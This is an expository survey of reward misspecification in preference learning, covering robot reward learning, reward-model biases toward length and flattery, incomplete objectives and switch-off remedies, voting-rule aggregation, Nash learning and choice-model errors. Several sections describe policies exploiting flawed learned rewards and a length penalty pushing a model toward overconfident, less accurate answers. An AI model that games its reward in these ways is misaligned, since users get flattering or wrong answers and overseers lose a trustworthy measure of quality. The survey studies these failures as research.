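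Poor optimisation does not explain these failures, because the learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than it gave the good ones.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position rise and fall together. The network learned to reward the signed difference, which keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, high spinning speed happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the data, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and spinning speeds, greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the true reward uses the misleading input.

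The network in the feeding task had the inputs it needed, so runs in which the spoon went behind the head could in principle have corrected it. Even more data of the same kind raised the success rate from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set. Scratching hardly improved. A good scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, to have moved since the last contact, and to press gently enough. The network had the measurements needed to work this out, but neither more data nor a larger network was sufficient. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. A feature can therefore be missing in practice even when the learner has all the inputs needed to compute it.

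### When the feature is missing

Tien and colleagues also ran the feeding task without the inputs that describe the food, and the success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. Because of omitted-variable bias, the network had put more weight on the spoon's position, as well as on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that do not affect the true reward.

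A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time. The robot therefore didn't need to see the food to feed someone, but it did need a reward that took the food into account. The baseline of 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment, although both models had full information. This makes the exact size of the drop uncertain, but 4% is far below both figures.

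The missing feature also caused errors that were already large in training. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, where zero means equivalent. On the kind of behaviour found in the training data, hiding the food raised this distance from 0.165 to 0.684. Some of the other faulty rewards had looked closer to the truth on the training data than better ones did, and diverged only once a policy optimised them. This suggests that a missing feature will sometimes be easier to detect than a misleading correlation, although outside a simulation nobody has the true reward to compare with.

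### Length, lists and flattery

The reward models used to train chatbots read the whole answer, so they have access to features such as length. But the text may not reveal qualities people want in an answer, such as whether its claims are true or its advice works. If longer answers in the training data tend to be more thorough, the reward model can use length as a substitute for thoroughness.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for five such substitutes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. For each feature, they compared four reward models' preferences on 100 such pairs with the majority preference of three people.

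The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked the lists too. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people, who chose it about 50% of the time, but commercial chatbots acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time.

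These rates show that, when nothing else differs, reward models respond to features that people ignore or dislike. They don't measure how often the models go wrong on ordinary answers, because the padded and jargon-filled answers were deliberately bad.

Part of the cause was the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one, and the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The networks' size and inputs had not changed, so their hypothesis classes must already have contained better reward functions than the ones they had learned. In this respect they resemble the feeding robot that had all its inputs but had never seen a spoon behind the head. The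 experiment cannot show how much of the remaining 32.5% comes from information missing from the text.

Newer reward models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a significant preference for agreeing with the user in all five models it tested, though it was much weaker in the four newer ones. The direction of a bias can vary by subject. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), standard reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer answers on mathematical problems. The omitted-variable formula may explain this, because the learned weight on length depends on how length correlates with quality in the data, and long answers in mathematics may often be long because the reasoning went wrong.

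An obvious repair is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training a small Llama model with RLHF. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change when they ran the same training without the penalty. They conclude that the pressure to score well had shifted from length to confidence, which is plausible because hedging takes words. The model might also have lost some accuracy because it had less room to work out an answer. Either way, the penalty removed length as a substitute for quality but did not make the reward any better at measuring quality.

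Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers cannot establish whether the correction worked. The same reward, with the same test results, can help one starting policy and harm another. To find out, developers have to train a policy on the corrected reward and measure the policy's other features as well as the one they targeted. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to determine whether it had worked.

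### Attributes that compete for resources

An incomplete objective can do harm even if every weight in it has the right sign. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a user who wants more of each of several attributes of the world. The attributes share limited resources, so at some point getting more of one requires accepting less of another. The user gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The robot changes the world gradually and, in the long run, maximizes its objective.

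If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute and score higher.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The user's utility then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the robot optimises it. Without the first condition, there is no such guarantee. The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each further unit uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility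 gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The objective counts only revenue and engagement. If these two rise together, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, below its starting value, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The loss is limited because nothing pushes an attribute below zero. The unlimited harm in the theorem requires attributes that can get much worse than that.

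The model is optimistic in that its objective always rewards the included attributes. The delivery company's learned objective penalised speed, even though the manager liked speed. A learned objective can therefore give an included attribute the wrong sign, as well as neglect the attributes it omits.

### Limited impact and repeated updating

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to limit the robot's impact, so that it must leave all the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain on a suitable objective is then a gain for the user. This is difficult because someone has to make the robot preserve a large set of things that nobody has listed. Tien and colleagues tested a loosely similar idea, a penalty for straying from the kind of behaviour seen in the training data. The robot exploited the penalty too, and performance got worse.

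The other remedy is to let the user replace the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This fails if the robot can be wasteful, because it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot never reduces anything more than its objective requires, and they have the user pick the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. They prove that small improvements on this objective also improve the user's utility, provided that the robot changes the world slowly enough for the user to keep up. On the website, those attributes are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. The designers should then switch the robot off, which gives the best possible result, 20, instead of the 14.1 that the same objective leads to if the robot keeps running.

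Combining both remedies guarantees that the process converges to the best outcome if the utility function and the constraint meet some further conditions on their shape. But this guarantee assumes that the user can see the whole state of the world and knows how much she values every part of it. The model limits only how many attributes the objective can include. Repeated updating helps much less with a feature that nobody has thought of, at least until someone notices the damage.

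### Why partial objectives often work

Nearly every objective people give to machines or each other is incomplete, yet many work well. The model shows what must be different when they do.

A navigation app that minimises driving time ignores scenery and danger. But it can choose only among existing roads, most of which engineers and traffic laws keep reasonably safe, so the omitted attributes can't get much worse. The app may still send drivers down an ugly road to save a minute, which is a small example of what the model predicts.

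The model assumes that the objective always increases with each attribute and that the robot never stops pursuing it. Neither assumption is true of a thermostat that stops heating when the room reaches 20 degrees. If it kept raising the temperature, it would soon do worse on attributes its objective omits, such as the heating bill.

Human employees are a harder case, because they have many options and can pursue a goal for years. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that contracts between people are usually incomplete and depend on an external structure. A builder whose contract doesn't mention the neighbour's fence still knows not to knock it down, because the builder also has the law, local custom and some idea of what the customer would say. The robot in the model is connected to the user's utility only through its objective. Hadfield-Menell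 and Hadfield propose research on building AI systems that can use such a structure.

In other cases the optimisation is mild. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward for language models as a weighted sum of 89 separately scored behaviours. Raising the weight on one behaviour changed the models in the intended way and left the other measured behaviours fairly stable. However, they used the reward only to pick the best answer to each question from a fixed pool, then trained the models to imitate those answers. They leave open whether the results would survive stronger optimisation, and warn that the optimisation might exploit behaviours missing from the list.

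Some of these explanations will probably stop applying sooner than others. A system that has more options and optimises more thoroughly loses the protection that the navigation app and the mild selection procedure have. But an objective that is satisfied at some point, or a good understanding of what its instructions leave out, could still protect it.

Leaving out a feature can also help when the feature influences the people who label the data but shouldn't influence the result. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with a model that recommends one of two jobs to a person. They altered a growing share of the training preferences to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations. Policies trained with the weighted sum changed little, because its list of behaviours could register unequal treatment but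 not which group it favoured. Gaebler and colleagues add that the bias could still enter if other items on the list correlated with stereotyped recommendations, just as the courier's missing safety record affected the weight on speed.

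## Preferences that no single score can express

The robot that fed people without seeing the food lacked a feature. But a learner can have every relevant feature and still be unable to represent what people want if its model adds up a separate score for each step, or uses one score per option for everyone's preferences.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, an agent passes through a series of states and takes an action in each. The usual reward function, called Markov, depends only on the current state and action. The agent maximises its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor per step. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising such a total can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

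In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task a person has in mind from the reward function meant to convey it. They consider tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each format, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward function can convey.

Their smallest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a woman wants fish at one meal a day and lentils at the other, and doesn't mind which meal has the fish. The states are lunch and dinner, so a reward function can give a number to each dish at each meal. Whatever the numbers are,

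total(fish, lentils) + total(lentils, fish) = total(fish, fish) + total(lentils, lentils)

because each side contains the same four rewards. The two days she likes therefore can't both score higher than the two she dislikes. Discounting doesn't help, since it only rescales the dinner rewards.

A learner restricted to such rewards will still fit one to her choices. Suppose her true utility is 1 for a mixed day and 0 for the others, and she chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. If the data compare all pairs of days equally often, the best fit gives all four days the same score. If the data only compare all-lentil days with days that have one fish meal, the learner finds that fish adds 1 at either meal. This fits all the recorded comparisons, but the learner then recommends fish twice a day, which she likes no better than lentils twice a day.

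The problem disappears if the description of dinner includes what she had for lunch. So a task that no reward can express with one set of states may be expressible with another. Abel and colleagues keep the states fixed partly because rewards that depend on the whole history are hard to learn, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly. The limit on what rewards can express matters less for a chatbot whose reward model scores a complete answer given the whole prompt than for a robot whose reward model scores each movement separately.

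Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward function exists. A policy's expected total reward is a sum of the individual rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, so the check reduces to a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward functions used together can express any set of deterministic policies, which avoids the problem at least for tasks of this type.

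### Several objectives, and risk

A weighted sum can't always combine several reward functions in the way designers want. Suppose a care robot can spend its day with Ann, spend it with Bob, or divide its time between them. The first plan gives Ann a reward of 10 and Bob 0, the second gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and the third gives each of them 5. The designers want the worse-off patient to do as well as possible, so they prefer the third plan. With weights v and w on the two patients, the plans' weighted sums are 10v, 10w and 5v + 5w. The last is the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can make it higher than both.

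Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this. If any single Markov reward function ranks policies the same way as a rule for combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward function therefore cannot express maximising the worst result, giving one objective strict priority, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

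A similar limit applies to risk aversion. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. The guaranteed option then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Taking the square root of each step's reward instead does not have the same effect, because rewards of 1 and 1 would then score the same as rewards of 4 and 0, even though the totals are 2 and 4.

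No choice of reward function can express risk aversion in every environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank every possible sequence of states and actions identically, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their totals differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. A risk-averse agent needs to know how much reward it has already collected before deciding whether to gamble, and the current state may not record this. A suitable reward function may exist for a particular environment, but designing it requires detailed knowledge of that environment, and it may fail in another. The same is true of instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start".

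These results require the reward function to rank all policies correctly. A Markov reward function can make any deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state, so the weaker requirement of making one chosen policy optimal can be met for all such policies. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. This seems right for preference learning, where most comparisons are between imperfect behaviours. Skalse and Abate don't work out how much utility a designer loses by approximating one of these tasks with an ordinary reward function.

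### Cycles

Three housemates rank tea, coffee and cocoa. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers coffee, then cocoa, then tea, and the third prefers cocoa, then tea, then coffee. Each housemate is consistent, but the majority prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, each by two votes to one.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each option's average win rate, provided that the two options in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. When the data compare all three drinks equally often, each drink wins two thirds of the time against one rival and one third against the other, which averages to one half. Only equal scores reproduce this, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, when in fact one drink in each pair wins 67% of the time. The scores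 are equal because the average win rates are equal, even though none of the housemates is indifferent between any two drinks.

An uneven mix of comparisons breaks the tie arbitrarily. If half the comparisons are between tea and coffee, and each of the other two pairs makes up a quarter, tea gets the highest score, 0.13 above cocoa, even though two thirds of the votes between tea and cocoa favour cocoa.

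Munos and colleagues propose to drop the scores. They train a preference model that takes two answers as input and predicts how often people prefer the first. A policy's win rate against another policy is then the average of these predictions over answers drawn from each. They look for the policy whose worst win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

best policy = the π that maximises (the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π beats π′))

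This amounts to a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy and tries to win the comparison. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player gains by switching. An equilibrium always exists if policies may choose at random, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival. For the housemates, this policy serves each drink a third of the time. Serving only tea would lose to serving only cocoa by two to one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) relates the idea to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Fishburn studied in 1984.

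Now suppose a hundred people share the housemates' three rankings, 34 with the first and 33 with each of the others. Tea's average win rate rises to 50.5%, so a policy that maximises the fitted score with no penalty serves only tea, although 66 people prefer cocoa. The equilibrium policy hardly changes. It serves tea and cocoa 34% of the time each and coffee 32%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium represents a varied population better and doesn't change abruptly when the mix of people shifts slightly.

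Whether the random policy is better depends on the goal. If each housemate values her first choice at 2, her second at 1 and her last at 0, every policy gives an average utility of 1, so the random policy doesn't make the housemates better off on average. Its advantage is that no majority would vote to replace it with another policy.

Maximizing the average score and winning the most comparisons can favor different choices even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose a system must either always give the middle answer, or give the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best answer one third of the time. The second option has the higher average score, 0.73 compared with 0.69, but the first wins 50.5% of comparisons between them.

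Munos and colleagues train a language model towards the equilibrium by playing it against an opponent that blends its current policy with the reference policy. The preference model's output serves as the reward, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. They prove that this converges in the simplest setting, where the policy is a table of probabilities. They also trained six models this way to summarise text and had a large Google model judge the summaries. The judge preferred the best of the six to an RLHF model 60% of the time, and the other five between 28% and 56% of the time. They say the comparison isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because the underlying preference and reward models differ. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points to a possible instability in a simpler version, where the model plays only against itself, and proposes a more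 stable algorithm.

Cycles may not be common enough to justify this extra complexity on their own. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, and Tang and colleagues found that models that could represent cycles predicted Chatbot Arena votes about as well as a single rating did. Another advantage of the pairwise approach is that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, a preference model's predictions do not depend on which pairs the developers compared.

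### One score for people who differ

Disagreement between people can mislead a learner even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people value option A at 1 and option B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Each person always chooses the option she values more. A wins 60% of comparisons, so its fitted score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, even though A's average utility is 0.6 and B's is 4.

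The fitted scores predict the overall proportion of choices perfectly, but a difference of 0.41 does not measure how strongly people in general prefer A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Here the hidden context is who is choosing. If every pair of options is compared equally often and the model can give each option any score, the fitted model ranks options by their average win rate, as Tang and colleagues also proved. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is the same ranking produced by a voting rule called the Borda count.

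With two options the Borda count agrees with the majority, but a third option can change the result. The table adds an option C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60% | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Value to the 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Win rate when only A and B are compared | 60% | 40% | |
| Average win rate when all three are compared | 60% | 70% | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, 0.31 above A, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. B rises because everyone prefers it to C, while the 40% prefer C to A.

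The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 40% and A comes first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand the training process could influence a reward model in this way.

Their example of the harm is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the service for most students and greatly harms those who need the money.

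Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit does rank options by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution, under a mild further condition. In the example with A and B, the distributions differ because people disagree far more about B. In general, each person's contribution to an option's Borda count is the option's percentile among her own utilities, so strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average.

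No other learning method can solve this using comparisons alone. Suppose the 40% valued B at 1 instead of 10. Every choice would stay the same, but A would now have the higher average utility, 0.6 against 0.4. A method that uses only the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited data.

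### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' partial remedy is to learn a range of scores for each option. In one version, the model gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large s suggests that people, or the standards they were applying, disagree about that option. A second version learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels, so the distribution can have any shape.

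Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions of the model on a public data set in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The models had no information about which standard applied to each comparison. To measure the effect of this hidden context, they computed the share of variation in scores that the text of the answers explained. In the first version, this was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data, and 53% for the two combined. The second version showed the same pattern with lower percentages, so a single percentage means little without something to compare it with.

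The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of such prompts. The second version did worse, at 32%, when Siththaranjan and colleagues used its average scores. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each range instead, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model. So most of the benefit came from being cautious about answers on which the two standards disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured only the reward models' preferences and did not train chatbots on the new scores.

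Learning a range does not get around their impossibility theorem. The range can show that people disagree about B, but comparisons still can't show whether the minority values B at 1 or at 10.

### Linear scores can overrule everyone

The Borda result assumes that any option can have any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the case where scores must be linear in a fixed set of features, as they are in the last layer of a typical reward model. In their setting, each person's ranking also comes from a linear function of these features, so the class can represent each person individually.

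"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" tests fitted rankings against two conditions from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some linear ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method returns that ranking. The paper proves that linear Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both, as can fitting with nearly any other convex loss function.

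In one example, two cakes contain no cinnamon and have zero and one spoonful of sugar. Two others have three spoonfuls of sugar each, with 100 and 101 milligrams of cinnamon. Nine in ten people prefer sweeter cakes and the rest prefer less sweet ones, but everyone slightly likes cinnamon and uses it to decide between equally sweet cakes. Everyone therefore prefers the cake with 101 milligrams to the one with 100. But if the data include every pair equally often, the best linear fit gives cinnamon a negative weight and ranks the cake with 100 milligrams higher.

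This happens because 90% of people choose the sweeter cake whether the difference is one spoonful or three. A linear score for sugar predicts more agreement when the difference is larger, and a negative weight on cinnamon corrects for this because the sweetest cakes contain it. The one-milligram difference is too small to affect the fit much, even though people are unanimous about it. An unrestricted score would match the unanimous preference, so the failure comes from the combination of varied preferences and a restricted hypothesis class.

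Ge and colleagues construct a different voting method that always satisfies both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates them less often than linear Bradley-Terry does, on both artificial and real preferences, but says that the algorithm needs a more efficient approximation when there are many options. It is unclear how often large reward models have this problem, because the theorem assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually train the features along with the last layer.

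### How much average utility can be lost

In the examples with A and B, everyone chose without error. Random errors can reveal how strongly people feel, because someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B. If the same 60% and 40% chose by the Bradley-Terry rule, A would win only 44% of comparisons and the fit would correctly rank B first. But random errors don't always correct the ranking. If the majority valued A at 3, A would win 57% of comparisons and rank first, although its average utility would be 1.8, compared with 4 for B.

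Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the largest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility. They find that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, roughly β/2 when β is large. Here β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, as in Boltzmann choice, and utilities run from 0 to 1.

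Examples with losses close to this bound are easy to construct. Let β be 20, so the bound is about 10. Suppose 69% of people value A at 0.05 and B at 0, and 31% value A at 0 and B at 1. The majority often choose B by mistake, but A still wins 50.4% of comparisons, so both Nash learning and a Bradley-Terry fit select A. A's average utility is about 0.035, while B's is 0.31, about nine times as high.

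RLHF has a worse guarantee than Nash learning. The gap becomes exponentially larger when the policy has to stay close to the reference policy, and RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the answers in each comparison are not independent draws from the same distribution. These guarantees describe worst cases and do not show how much utility RLHF usually loses. Gölz and colleagues mention that the analysis of RLHF is complicated because it depends on the size of the differences between rewards as well as on their order. The exact distortion of RLHF is still unknown, including when the answers come from the reference policy itself, as they often do in practice.

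### Whether average utility is the right target

Ranking A above B is an error only if the developers wanted the option with the higher average utility, and it is correct if they wanted the option the majority prefers.

The main argument for average utility is that it accounts for how much people care. Failing to do so causes the problem in the Pell Grant example. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem adds some support. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, suppose that each member of a group has a utility function and the group has one too. If the group is indifferent between any two gambles that give each member the same expected utility, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A group that accepts this condition can't, in general, rank options by Borda count. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and an equal-weighted average makes sense only if a utility of 10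 means the same for one person as for another.

The example depends mostly on that assumption. If each person's utilities ran from 0 to 1, A would have the higher average, so the case for B requires evidence that the minority cares ten times as much. Comparisons can't provide this evidence, and people who know that strong preferences count for more have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the Borda count, warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

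Voting rules avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. Ge and colleagues argue that these rules suit questions on which people legitimately differ, since there is no common true score for a statistical method to estimate. But *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites Arrow's theorem on rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Unless such a rule makes one person a dictator, it cannot always respect unanimous preferences and also keep the order of A and B independent of what people think about C. The Borda count fails the second requirement, as the table showed.

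Developers who fit a single reward model to pooled comparisons have therefore adopted a voting rule, usually without deciding to. The Borda count may be reasonable for decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as a chatbot's default tone, but many others can vary from person to person. If a system can tell which group a person belongs to, it can give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, for an average utility of 4.6, higher than either option gives alone.

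## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A learner that can represent the true utility function may still not find it if its model of how people choose is wrong. When people choose by a different rule than the learner assumes, the learner adjusts its utility estimates to compensate.

### A procrastinator

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing raises it by a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The learner knows how much working lowers her utility but has to infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and finishes on the ninth.

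A perfectly rational Alice would not do this. If R were greater than the cost, she would work on day one, because waiting only shrinks the reward. If R were smaller, she would never work. A learner that assumes near-optimal choice, with an unknown amount of random noise, therefore treats each day of relaxing as evidence that R is small. After six days it is very confident that R is below 1, so that the task isn't worth Alice's trouble. When she finishes on the last day, its average estimate of R ends up only slightly above where it started, because the learner now puts her whole record down to noise. (A surprisingly high estimate of noise can be a sign that the model is wrong.)

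Steinhardt and Evans's other learner allows that Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring about finishing. In a common version of hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + k × d. Suppose k is 1, the effort of working is worth −1 to Alice, finishing is worth 2.5, and the reward arrives the day after she works. Working today then feels worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow feels worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts the work off each day. On day nine she can't put it off any longer, and she works because 0.25 is more than the zero she would get from not working.

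A learner that knew Alice's k could learn more from her than from a rational person. Her delay shows that R is below 3, and her work on the last day shows that it is above 2. A rational person who worked on day one would show only that R is above 1. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that some biases likewise helped a learner that knew about them, while others hindered it. It also found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did much more damage than the biases themselves.

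In practice, the learner might not see day nine. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most behavioural data consist of short records of many people, and a record of Alice's first six days would contain nothing to correct the wrong conclusion.

Wrong assumptions about what people know or can do distort the utilities we infer in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. If we assume that people remember everything, a woman who often resets her passwords because she forgets them may seem to want to reset them.

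### Which deviations are harmless

Not every wrong choice model leads to a wrong conclusion. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which deviations a learner can tolerate. They treat a choice model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. If people really choose by g and the learner assumes f, then with unlimited data the learner finds a reward function for which

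f(learned reward) = g(true reward)

The model f is robust to g if this equation guarantees that the learned and true reward functions are equivalent. Skalse and Abate also require that f leads to an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

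So f tolerates a deviation only if the person behaves exactly as f predicts for some reward function equivalent to her own. Skalse and Abate apply this to three common choice models. The optimality model assumes that people always take a best action. The Boltzmann model, extended to sequences of decisions, assumes that people are more likely to take an action the more total reward it would lead to if they acted optimally afterwards. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that people maximise their total reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

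| Assumed choice model | Deviations that preserve the optimal policies | Deviations that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as every action has some probability and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Any, as long as the person acts as the model predicts for some reward function with the same optimal policies | A wrong weight on the bonus |

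A learner that wrongly assumes Boltzmann choice can still identify the best option. Suppose the customer who values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0 takes tea 80% of the time and otherwise picks coffee or water at random, which is not Boltzmann choice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 scores tea 2.08 above the other two and serves tea. But it gives coffee and water the same score, so it can't choose between them when the tea runs out.

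Alice falls outside even this broad range of harmless deviations, because she takes the worse action on each of the first eight days. All three models also fail if the learner has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where the person's actions lead. The result about discounting surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers often pick a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. However, the result concerns only whether the optimal policies match exactly, so a learned reward function that is almost right counts as a failure, just like one that is completely wrong.

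### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, tell these apart using a distance between reward functions called STARC. Many changes to a reward function don't affect how it ranks policies. STARC removes the part of each reward function that such changes can remove, scales the rest to length 1, and takes half the ordinary distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

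Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three standard models, a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more. They explain this with an agent that can travel to its destination directly or through an intermediate stop. If its discount factor is 0.95, adding 0.95x to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting x from the reward for the next step cancel out. With a discount factor of 0.96, the same changes make the route through the stop worse by 0.01x, and x can be arbitrarily large.

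Suppose a woman can take an advance worth 95.5 to her now that costs her 100 next month. She multiplies next month's utility by 0.95, so the advance is worth 95.5 − 95 = 0.5 to her. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she accepts it 62% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.96 also infers from the 62% that the advance is worth 0.5. But under her true reward function, a discount factor of 0.96 makes it worth 95.5 − 96 = −0.5. If the designers use 0.96 to plan on her behalf, they will take the advance under the learned reward function when they should decline it under the true one. The STARC distance between the two functions is 1, because they rank the only two policies in opposite orders.

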